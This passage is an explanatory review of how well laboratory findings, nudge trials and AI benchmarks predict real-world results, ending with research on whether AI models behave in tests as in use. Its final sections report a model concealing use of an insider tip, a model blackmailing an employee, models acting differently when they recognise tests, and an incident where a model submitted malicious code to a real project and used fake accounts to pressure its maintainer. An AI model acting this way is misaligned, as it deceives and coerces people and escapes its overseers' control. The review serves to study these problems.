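 One is fewer than that, but the 48 results overlap too much for the count to exclude a weak relationship.

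The meta-analysis that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) published with their study found similar results in earlier papers. About 40% of the correlations in those papers were statistically significant, and the average was 0.14. With a correlation that small, people's choices in a game account for about 2% of the variation in what they do elsewhere. An employer who used a dictator game to find generous staff would do little better than by picking at random.

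As with the laboratory memory tasks, this does not show that experiments with these games lead to wrong conclusions about causes. A single request is also a poor measure of how generous someone is in general.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A published effect can also shrink in later tests because the original estimate was too large. The best evidence on this concerns nudges, such as simpler letters or reminders, which change how a choice is presented but leave people's options and financial incentives much the same. Many governments have teams that design and test nudges.

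For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial run by two of the largest such teams in the United States. They compared 126 of these trials with nudge trials from academic journals. The comparison is between published trials and trials at scale, not between the laboratory and the field. The table combines the paper's main results with details from an earlier version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020).

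| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The effects are in percentage points. If 20% of people would normally get a vaccine, an effect of 1.4 points means 21.4% get one after the nudge.

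DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials make worse. Using the figures in the table, a trial that can reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so its estimate must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, such a trial can find a significant benefit only if its estimate is more than three times the true effect. Published estimates therefore tend to be too high, whereas the government teams kept a record of every trial, whatever the result.

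Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. Of the 7.3 points between the two averages, roughly 5 come from selective publication and 2 from these differences, though the exact split depends on the statistical model. In the 2020 version, DellaVigna and Linos thought publication bias could account for the whole gap.

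The published record also seems to have misled people. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and others to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median guess was 4 percentage points, though people who ran nudges professionally guessed about 2.

Laboratory studies have the same problem. Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 published laboratory experiments in economics, and the effects averaged 66% of their original size, even though the repeated experiments were also done in a laboratory. If the laboratory effects in research on work were exaggerated by as much, correcting them would lower their average from 0.25 to about 0.17, close to the field average of 0.14. But the field effects may be exaggerated too, in which case the setting would matter more than this comparison suggests. To tell how much of the difference comes from the setting and how much from exaggeration, researchers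 need to repeat the laboratory experiment with a large sample alongside the field study.

### Whether the checked findings are typical

The rates of agreement in reviews like Mitchell's don't apply to unchecked findings, because researchers' choice of what to check is clearly not even roughly random.

Findings that are checked in the field are probably more reliable than those that aren't. Field studies are expensive, so researchers have good reason to save them for effects that are large and have survived several laboratory tests. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that their method favoured successful lines of research, because a meta-analysis requires many studies on the same topic. Researchers can also choose a setting where they expect the effect to appear, and they might not publish a field study if it doesn't.

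Selective testing and publication could make laboratory findings appear to hold in the field more often than they do. Suppose, as an invented example, that psychologists have 1,000 laboratory findings, of which 500 would hold in the field. They can partly guess which ones, so they test 60 that would hold and 30 that would not. Two thirds of these checks succeed. If half of the failures then go unpublished, a reviewer will find 60 successes and 15 failures and report that 80% of laboratory findings hold in real conditions, when the true figure is 50%.

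Mitchell's data allow a rough correction for effect size. Only about half of the laboratory effects he collected were small. If 80% of unchecked effects are small, 15% medium and 5% large, and effects of each size change direction as often as they did in his review, the overall rate of direction changes rises from 14% to about 19%. This reweighting, the same as in the transport formula, corrects only for size. Unchecked effects may also rest on fewer studies or on studies whose results owe more to chance.

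But the bias could run the other way. Some researchers run field studies because they doubt a laboratory result, and they look for a setting where it might fail. List chose a market where dealers could cheat without the buyer noticing. In the invented example, sceptics who tested 30 good findings and 60 bad ones would see only a third succeed. Journals may also prefer failures, because a famous result that fails in real life makes a more interesting article than one that holds. Coppock and Green thought that journals might favour either extreme.

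Researchers may be least likely to check the most dependable findings. Few would run a field study to confirm that people remember a short shopping list better than a long one. Only five of Mitchell's 217 comparisons came from the area that covers basic experiments on perception, memory and similar processes. If effects in this area hold almost everywhere, his review understates how well psychology's laboratory findings as a whole hold up outside the laboratory.

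In social psychology, the first bias seems likely to be stronger. Most field studies there come from people who believe in the effect or want to use it, and few come from professional sceptics like List. A new, small effect in social psychology is therefore probably less reliable outside the laboratory than Mitchell's figures suggest. There are too few comparisons to say whether the same is true of perception and memory.

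Researchers could measure the bias by choosing findings at random and testing each one in real conditions. With 30 findings, the estimated success rate would usually be within about 18 percentage points of the true one, which is enough to tell a discipline where most results hold from one where most do not.

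## Whether AI benchmarks predict performance in real use

AI researchers face the same conflict between control and realism when they measure what a model can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that every model takes the same test. Companies and governments treat the scores as a guide to how useful or dangerous a model will be, but usefulness and danger also depend on conditions that the test leaves out. In most cases that researchers have checked, the models, or the people using them, did worse in realistic conditions than the scores suggested. But most of those checks used models that companies have since replaced with much better ones.

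### What a benchmark holds constant

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a well-known programming benchmark of the same name, which contains 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The model scores a point if its code passes tests written by the people who originally fixed the problem.

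Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, so one model can't beat another by getting easier work. But benchmark designers need problems that come with good tests, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Research Update* (2025) that such problems may be more clearly specified than most programming work. The answers to fixed tasks can also end up in a model's training data, which in effect lets the model cheat. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the common criticisms of benchmarks.

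Automatic scoring is quick and needs no human reviewer, but it only covers qualities that a program can test. It doesn't measure whether the documentation is clear or whether another programmer could maintain the code. According to OpenAI, tests from real projects can also be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change and they may reject a different solution that works.

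Most benchmarks also leave out users. The model gets a complete written request and one attempt at it. In daily use, people describe their problem badly, misread the answer or send the work back for changes, so leaving them out can make a model look better or worse than it is in practice.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put this in a formula. The behaviour of a system in use is

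*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, such as its instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. A typical benchmark fixes *S* and ignores *C*, much as an ordinary mock-jury study fixes the jurors' belief that their verdict is hypothetical. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One sends each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. The clinics will get different advice, and no test of the model alone could reveal which of them is safer.

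Vishwarupe and colleagues also found an interaction between *M* and *S*. They gave three leading models the same instructions to help users check their answers. The instructions raised one model to the highest possible score and had no measurable effect on another. A company that tests its instructions on one model could therefore be wrong about their effect on another.

### Three approaches to benchmark design

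Mook's defence of artificial experiments applies well to claims about what a model can do. If a model proves a previously unproved theorem, it can prove theorems, even if the test barely resembled a mathematician's normal work. Standard tests are also useful because researchers who share datasets can quickly confirm or refute each other's results, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. But Nguyen also notes that researchers often revise their conclusions about which method is best when they change the experimental setup.

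Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) would use benchmarks as a first stage of assessment. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, they start from the view that tests before release often fail to predict performance at work. They compare a benchmark score to the share of jumps that a high jumper has cleared. A share of 85% is not much help in predicting the next jump unless we also know how high the bars were, whereas it does help to know that the athlete can clear two metres.

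They therefore rated benchmark questions for how much each one demands of 18 capabilities, such as working memory, and estimated the level of demand at which each model begins to fail. They also asked 410 employees how important the same capabilities were in their jobs. Comparing the models' results with the employees' ratings produces a shortlist of tasks that might suit a model, which a company would then test in a pilot. The employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it their jobs required, so a model could closely match a job's profile and still be unable to do the job.

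A third group of researchers tries to make benchmarks realistic from the start. Li and colleagues invited 23 people who work in or study journalism to a workshop, where they discussed how to test models on uses such as fact-checking and summarising. The main obstacle to this approach is the time it takes experts. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, observe that experts write good test material slowly, while language models write it quickly but often make it unrealistic. In their study, social workers who use chatbots to prepare for meetings with teachers filled in a structured template describing the situations they deal with, and a language model used the template to write test questions.

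Truong and colleagues measure the realism of the content with

Realism = 1 − (*d* − *d*ₙ)/(*d*ᶠ − *d*ₙ)

where *d* is the distance between the generated questions and questions from real users, according to a program that represents the meaning of texts as numbers. *d*ₙ is the usual distance between one sample of real questions and another, and *d*ᶠ is the distance between real questions and random noise. If *d* is 0.4, *d*ₙ is 0.2 and *d*ᶠ is 1.0, the realism is 0.75. Social workers also found the questions more realistic than ones a model had written from a short description and some examples.

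The score measures only resemblance, so a model could do well on the questions and still be no help in the meeting the social worker is preparing for.

### How often anyone checks a benchmark

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They mainly examined construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure, for example whether a high score on a "reasoning" test reflects reasoning. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Bean and colleagues warn that benchmarks with weak links to the abilities they are named after can misdirect research and policy.

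Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks related to alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people want). Two trained coders recorded which of eight features of real use each benchmark scored, such as whether the model asks for clarification when a request is vague. None of the 16 scored whether an answer helps the user check it. In the main group of 11, only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works.

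The audit also found that a test built from realistic material can still be unrealistic. Chatbot Arena, in which people talk to two models and vote for the better answer, got partial credit on four of the eight features. Arena-Hard, which uses questions selected from Chatbot Arena but drops the rest of the conversation, got partial credit on only one.

Both reviews examined how researchers build benchmarks but didn't compare scores with what happened after the models' release, so they can't show how often anyone makes that comparison or how often the scores are misleading. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that test results before release don't reliably predict how a system performs in use. They also say that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes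 in tests or recognise that they are being tested. Without a count of how often researchers check scores against real use, the best evidence comes from the few checks they have described in detail.

### Whether programmers would accept the code

In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged none ready to use, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on such tasks. This suggests that the model had done much of the work, which pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure.

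A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified itself. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, along with 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were written by AI.

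The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary even when the work was good enough the first time. This makes it less clear what the models' results should be compared with. METR found that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the automatic tests, 35 percentage points more than the share the maintainers would have accepted. The gap was 24 points after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers had been with human work. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

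The size of the gap seems to depend on the model, so the benchmark may also mislead people who only want to compare models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 on 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. The scores are almost equal, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models at code quality.

METR does not think the study reveals a permanent limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems. The maintainers' acceptance rate improved more slowly than the test scores, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best when released. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

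### Whether AI makes developers faster

Most programmers use AI as an assistant, so a better check is whether it saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial of this. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

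Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The slowdown surprised many experts, because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

An earlier trial at Google had found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The engineers, AI tools and code also differed between the two trials, so nobody can tell how much the fixed task contributed to the different results, or whether a laboratory result failed in the field. Paradis and colleagues warned against assuming that their result would apply more broadly.

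In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
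| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable, because AI had become so useful that people no longer wanted to work without it. Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks in which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

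Suppose, for example, that AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks out of ten and 60% on the other four, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 30%, but if developers withhold the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find only 10%. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developers' work. METR concluded that recent models probably speed developers up, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure by how much.

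Asking developers is not a good substitute. In a later survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But people in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI was helping them. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey.

METR has since gone back to a more controlled design. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the result covers only one task, which METR chose, whereas the first trial was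 unusual in letting developers choose their own.

Even a reliable measure of time per task would leave out what happens to the code afterwards. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports research from MIT and Wharton on more than 100,000 developers. Developers using tools that write and edit code alongside them produced 741% more lines of code and proposed 65% more changes to projects, but released only 20% more software. The researchers attributed this gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to review and test the code, so a benchmark could correctly measure how well a model writes code but poorly predict how much software a company will finish.

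### Medical advice, diagnosis and screening

Bean also led *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised Oxford study of how members of the public use language models for medical decisions. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

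When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The models had enough knowledge to help, but people often left out important details or did not pick out the correct suggestion from the conversation.

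The researchers also replaced the people with language models that played patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict the failures either. Simulating users may not make a benchmark realistic, because the simulated users may describe their symptoms better than people do.

The Oxford study was still a simulation, since the participants were not ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read the answer carefully. All three models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The study is therefore weaker evidence about how well people do with current models than about how tests without users can mislead.

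Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had to ask questions and order tests instead of receiving all the facts at once. Generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in the same way.

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
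| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The system did much better than the physicians on both sets of cases, but its lead was smaller on the typical ones, so the choice of cases affects how large the advantage looks. A simulated case also supplies accurate information whenever the system asks the right question, whereas a real patient may forget when the pain started or be too embarrassed to mention a symptom. The study is good evidence that the system can reason from medical facts to a diagnosis, but it did not test whether patients would be healthier if a hospital used the system.

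A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening came much closer to answering that kind of question. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and gave no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

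A benchmark of stored scans could have measured how well the AI recognises tumours, but it could not have shown whether radiologists would rely on the AI too much or ignore it, or whether the additional cancers mattered. The trial therefore also counted cancers that doctors found between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

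So performance in real use is not always worse than a controlled test suggests. Screening may be an easier case than medical advice because the AI does one narrow task with standard images, and trained staff use its output in a set way. In the formula, *S* and *C* vary much less between a test and a clinic than between a test and home use by a worried person.

### A benchmark made of real jobs

Some newer benchmarks include some of the real working conditions that older ones leave out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark made up of freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude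 Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index improves on SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are whole jobs and people judge the results. But the AI works from a finished brief with no client involved, so it can't ask what the client meant or revise the work after feedback. The index also leaves out jobs that mainly involve dealing with people, such as tutoring.

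Another omission is the cost of finding out whether the work is any good. Suppose a client tries an AI first and hires a professional if the result isn't good enough. Let *p* be the AI's success rate, *a* the price of using it, *v* the cost of checking its work and *H* the professional's fee. Trying the AI first saves money if

*a* + *v* < *pH*.

If the AI succeeds 41.3% of the time, trying it first on a $600 job is worthwhile when using it and checking its work cost less than about $248. At a 2.5% success rate, the limit was $15. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work and accept the delay, which may be true for an animation but not for a structural drawing.

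This is why Prunty and colleagues care more about whether failures are predictable than about how many there are. A client who knows which jobs an AI will fail at can send those straight to a professional and check the rest lightly, but the client cannot identify those jobs from the overall score on the index.

Even a benchmark that closely matches one kind of work may not predict performance in another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own work tasks. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees. One demanding employer is a small sample, but unlike most of the other checks, this one covers current models.

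### When the model changes before the study ends

Benchmarks are popular because a company can run one on a new model in a day, for much less than the cost of a trial, and compare the result with those of every earlier model. Imperfect scores can also be useful for tracking progress. If test scores always overstated the share of code that maintainers would accept by the same 24 points, subtracting 24 would correct them, and the ranking of the models would already be right. METR still advises forecasters to use benchmarks, as one piece of evidence among several.

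Field studies are slow by comparison. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and reported its final results in 2026. That delay was acceptable because hospitals can keep using the same screening system for years, but a language model may be out of date within months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026, so a two-year trial would have ended with results for a model that hardly anyone still used. Drug trials don't have this problem, because the drug stays the same from the efficacy trial to the end of the effectiveness trial.

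Companies can get faster results by measuring the work that people already do with their models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Sampling tasks from actual work is close to what Brunswik recommended, and OpenAI can repeat the measurement every month. But researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, so if they learn to avoid the ones it fails at, the success rate will rise even if the agent has not improved.

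An old field study can also remain useful if its main finding is about people rather than the model. The time reviewers need to read a page of code, or the details patients forget to mention, will probably change more slowly than the models do. Researchers could test this by repeating the Oxford study with each new generation of models, using the same medical situations and the same kind of participants. They would learn whether the gap between a model's knowledge and its users' decisions is closing, and after several rounds they could estimate how much a higher benchmark score helps users.

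## Whether AI models behave in tests as they do in use

Developers want to know both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. A model that can write malicious code may never do so unasked, and a benchmark of programming skill won't show whether it will. The evaluation gap described in the International AI Safety Report therefore applies to behavior as well as ability.

Misconduct is hard to study in ordinary use because it is rare. If a model deceives its user in one conversation in 100,000, a researcher who reads 10,000 conversations will probably find nothing. Provoking misconduct in real systems could also do harm, for example if a model given access to a company's actual accounts stole from them. Developers therefore mostly invent scenarios. They give the model a role, a goal and a temptation, along with imitation emails and tools, and record what it does.

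### A scenario study and its critics

In one study, researchers told a model to manage a share portfolio. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and another employee passed on an insider tip about a profitable trade. When the model later reported to the manager, it sometimes concealed that it had used the tip. In a similar scenario, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about the employee's affair in an email.

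Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that many such scenarios seem designed to produce unethical behaviour. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal, as the researchers behind it acknowledged in their supplementary material. The result doesn't show whether a model would do the same in a less contrived situation.

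The insider-trading paper had already answered this kind of criticism. It presented its single example as "an existence proof" and did not aim to say how likely the behaviour was in practice. This is Mook's defence, and it works for the claim the paper made. The study shows that the effect can be made to occur, which was worth knowing when many people doubted that a model would deceive anyone without being told to. It is not evidence that models often deceive their users, though some people cite it that way.

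Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers wrote down the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would appear by chance. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. In one of his longest "sentences", Nim used 16 signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results.

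Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They think the field relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to words such as "pretending", which imply that a model has human-like intentions.

One of their suggestions is to repeat a worrying experiment with harmless content. Suppose researchers tell a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps answering, which looks like resistance to shutdown. If the model is just as inconsistent when two instructions favour different desserts, the first result may only reflect conflicting instructions.

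The comparison with apes is fair to much of the early work. It fits less well with what AI researchers can do, because they can run the same scenario thousands of times, count every outcome and share the code. Scenario tests don't always find the behaviour researchers fear. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage.

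### When a model recognises the test

Psychologists have long worried that participants will guess the purpose of a study and act accordingly. Martin Orne called the cues that reveal the purpose "demand characteristics". Researchers therefore use cover stories, such as telling students sharing a meal with a stranger that the study was about taste. AI researchers face the same problem, which they call evaluation awareness.

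Psychologists can ask participants after a study what they thought it was about. AI researchers can ask a model the same question, and can often also read its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers or acts. The two methods can give very different results. In one set of AISI tests, the Anthropic model Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it about the purpose afterwards, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the suspicion, as it can with people, or the model may have suspected a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

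Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse than it would in use. If the model recognises that its conduct is being tested, it may behave better, which makes it look safer than it is. If it takes the people in a scenario to be simulated, it may behave worse, much as people do things in video games that they would never do in real life. Researchers therefore need to know what a model has recognised, as well as whether it has recognised anything.

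*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from developers' reports. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Anthropic also examined models' internal activity and found signs that they recognized they were being tested in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations.

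These figures show that models often recognise tests, but not that recognition changes what they do. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide better evidence of that. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Because they altered the awareness itself, the difference is evidence that awareness affects behaviour. They also found that training against covert misbehaviour reduced it but made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

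Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

*ED* = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

where *P*ₜ is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions and *P*ᵤ is its rate in conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer considers anything up to 10% in use acceptable. If test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, *ED* is −20 and the rate in use is 25%. The model has passed the test but is well over the limit.

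Even if a model behaves very differently in tests than in use, a test can show that it is able to do something, because it did it at least once. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model does it in use, although a researcher who knows the direction of the difference can still treat the result as an upper or lower limit. The difference most weakens claims that a model rarely does something it would have reason to hide in a test.

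One model might misbehave every time in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes the two conditions equally and reports one average, both models score 50%, and running the same test more often does not distinguish them. The evaluator has to measure the two rates separately, which is difficult because the rate in ordinary conditions, *P*ᵤ, is the unknown that the test was supposed to reveal.

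A model's behavior can differ between tests and use even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. AISI found that sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, differed by 24 points on its scale depending on whether users phrased their input as a question.

### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble ordinary use by building them from real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from users who allow the company to use their data and removed identifying information. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tool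 use.

This comes close to Brunswik's representative design and removes most of the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests, and checked how often the model's own reasoning had mentioned an alignment test.

| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
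| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated replies to real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Invented tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |

The middle column needs careful interpretation because, as Summerfield and colleagues point out, sorting other transcripts into tests and real conversations is different from a model recognising its own situation. The last column is more relevant, and it shows the same large gap.

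The researchers could also compare their forecasts with what happened after release, which most developers of tests cannot do. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their method after the model came out. They compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Number | Simulation was closer |
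|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |
| Rate changed by less | 9 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation beat the simple forecast overall on the measure they had chosen in advance. It was useful when something had changed but worse than doing nothing otherwise. The simulation did much better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 comparable cases with large changes, it correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common 12 times, compared with seven for the usual tests.

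Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with laboratory and field effects, individual figures can be far off even when the correlation is high.

The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between their simulated environment and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly, so better engineering might fix much of the problem.

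OpenAI could not do the same kind of check for the next model, GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company had changed its method too much to fairly compare its forecasts for that model with the real rates. In the same card, OpenAI forecasts rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a rise in banned sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and promises to make such checks a priority. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. This result is also a forecast, and checking it would require comparing it with the model's behaviour after release.

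Even an accurate simulation only estimates how a new model would behave in the conversations people had with the old one. If the new model is good enough for people to trust it with their bank accounts, the old conversations won't include the resulting opportunities to misuse that access.

The method can also miss very rare events. If a sample of one million conversations contains no cases of some disastrous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300 cases a day. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and want developers to keep using invented scenarios to look for rare dangers.

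OpenAI notes that outside researchers generally cannot see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error of the forecasts grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they correctly picked the better behaved of two models about 64% of the time. This is better than guessing, but too unreliable for an outsider to challenge a company's claims about a particular model.

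### Where realism stops helping

Realistic tests are harder to build when the model works as an agent, because it opens files, runs programs and reacts to the results. OpenAI used another model to imitate those results. At first, a checking model mistook the imitated results for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code, past examples and read-only network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

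Ordinary work contains few temptations, however, so a convincing copy of it will also contain few. Researchers who want to see how a model responds to a temptation have to add one, which makes the scenario less ordinary. For example, an AI office assistant would seldom discover an employee's affair just as that employee was about to block its goal. Even if the emails look realistic, the coincidence could lead the model to suspect a test.

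Researchers could connect the model to real systems instead, but its mistakes would do real harm. Even then, the model might not treat the setting as real, as AISI discovered by accident.

### Replaying a real incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 of how well models could break into computer systems. The target was a simulated company network, but AISI had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see everything they could do. After failing to break in, Mythos 5 turned to a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

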